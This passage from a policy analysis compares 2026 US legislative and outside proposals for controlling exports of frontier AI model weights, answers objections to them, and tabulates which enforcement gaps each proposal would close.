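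Other proposals have the same limit. A July bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A company can shut down its own service but not a copy on an army's computers. Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a release would keep weights from being published, but it would keep them from everyone. In November, three House members released an outline for a broad safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

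*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a House bill from July, comes closer to the subject in two definitions. It counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, as a "critical safety incident", and it defines "deploy" to include making a model available in foreign commerce for others to use, modify or copy. If developers had to report every critical safety incident promptly, BIS would learn of stolen weights sooner than it does now, perhaps soon enough to warn cloud companies.

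### Proposals from outside Congress

The quickest proposal is for BIS to write a new control-list entry for weights under ECRA, which would need no legislation. However, BIS could later remove the entry or decline to enforce it, and it did both with 4E091. A new entry also would not settle how export controls apply to hosted access.

Robert May's paper for the National Security Policy Center starts from the difficulty of proving who uses a file and for what. May proposes a registry of model weights and related software, covering any saved version of a language model, or any distillation process, "derived from American research". The registry would track files after distribution and give early warning of suspicious transfers. May also suggests an AI unit under the Director of National Intelligence to monitor hardware purchases and the spread of weights.

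A registry of each copy's first recipient would provide useful evidence, because if a file turned up at a military base, investigators would know whom to ask. But its scope is too wide to be practical, since nearly every language model derives from American research in some way and a single training run can produce hundreds of saved versions. May also wants to avoid interfering with open publication, and there is little to track once anyone can download a file anonymously. The people the government most wants to find would not register, and small changes to a file would make it hard to match with its entry. A registry limited to private copies of the most capable closed models would lose little and be far easier to run.

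Proposals could instead start from Khawam's argument that controls on open models work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint must be a place where someone subject to US law still has a decision to make. For an open model, one such place is the developer's decision to publish. After publication, the candidates are the chips needed to run or retrain the model at scale, and the Americans who might help a foreign military adapt it. Section 744.6 already restricts such help for military intelligence and certain weapons. Extending it to help for ordinary armies would limit what some of them could do with a downloaded model, without restricting the download.

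Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would regulate models within the United States. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this test too weak. It would protect strongly against arbitrary orders, and would have made the June order very hard to defend. But it would be the wrong test for exports, because the government may have good reason to refuse a sale of weights to a torpedo laboratory even though the sale creates no imminent catastrophe.

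Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) asks for more government power than that draft does. It proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a power to block risky training. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These controls on development might slow the arrival of models that a foreign army would want, but they would not determine who may have a copy.

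### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is that controls on weights would hurt American developers. They depend on foreign researchers, and a rule that treats every foreign employee as a foreign destination would shut out people who built the models. Foreign customers may also hesitate to rely on a service that the US government can suddenly switch off. Exemptions would solve much of the staffing problem. The 2025 rule had one, and Commerce added one to the June controls on Mythos 5 after two weeks. Writing the exemption into the statute would be safer than relying on officials to add it. The worry about customers is a stronger argument against controlling hosted access than against controlling copies, which very few customers receive.

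Critics also doubt that a control would achieve anything, because if a Chinese developer has published a comparable model, refusing a licence for an American one only moves the sale elsewhere. BIS accepted this reasoning in 2025, when it designed its entry so that the threshold would rise with the best published model. A rising threshold would also work in a new law, and would confine the control to models with a real lead. That lead may last only months, but it can still matter if the model finds weaknesses in software, because defenders can use the time to repair them. It matters much less for routine work such as translation, where an army would gain little from a slightly better model.

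The strongest objection after June is that officials could use a broad power arbitrarily. In August a group of senators asked the administration for the public process and standards it uses to decide whether a model is risky enough to restrict. Their letter, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), covers restrictions on release, export and foreign nationals' access, among others. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models.

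Officials can reply that a foreign army could use a published standard to decide which models to seek, and developers could use it to stay just below the line. This is a reasonable concern for the details of a test, which could go in the classified annex, but much less so for the rest. Developers need to know what kind of ability triggers a restriction, which recipients the government is concerned about and how a restriction ends, and publishing this reveals very little. The ENFORCE Act would have made Commerce define the covered systems in regulations, but neither it nor the Remote Access Security Act would require the government to publish which recipients it is concerned about or how a restriction ends.

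### Which gaps each proposal would close

The table assumes that the government uses each power as fully as its terms allow.

| Proposal | Missing list entry | Proof of end use | Hosted access | Published weights | Foreign-made weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New control-list entry | Closes it | Not needed for listed models | No | No, unless BIS also amends § 734.7 | Only with a new foreign direct product rule |
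| § 744.21 extended to EAR99 items for China | No | Still needed, but now enough to require a licence | No | No | Only if subject to the EAR |
| ENFORCE Act (lapsed) | Express power to require licences | Not needed for covered models | Probably, for US providers | Possibly, subject to the First Amendment | Only when a US person is involved |
| Remote Access Security Act | No | Might allow a negligence standard for access | Yes, once Commerce writes a rule | No | Only if under US jurisdiction |
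| American AI Security Act | No | No | Review before release | Review before release | Unclear |
| May's registry | No | Some evidence of who received a copy | No | Tracking only | In principle, if derived from US research |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | No | Only by blocking the model for everyone | Only by blocking it before release | Unclear |
| Amodei's outline | No | No | No | Only by preventing the training | No |
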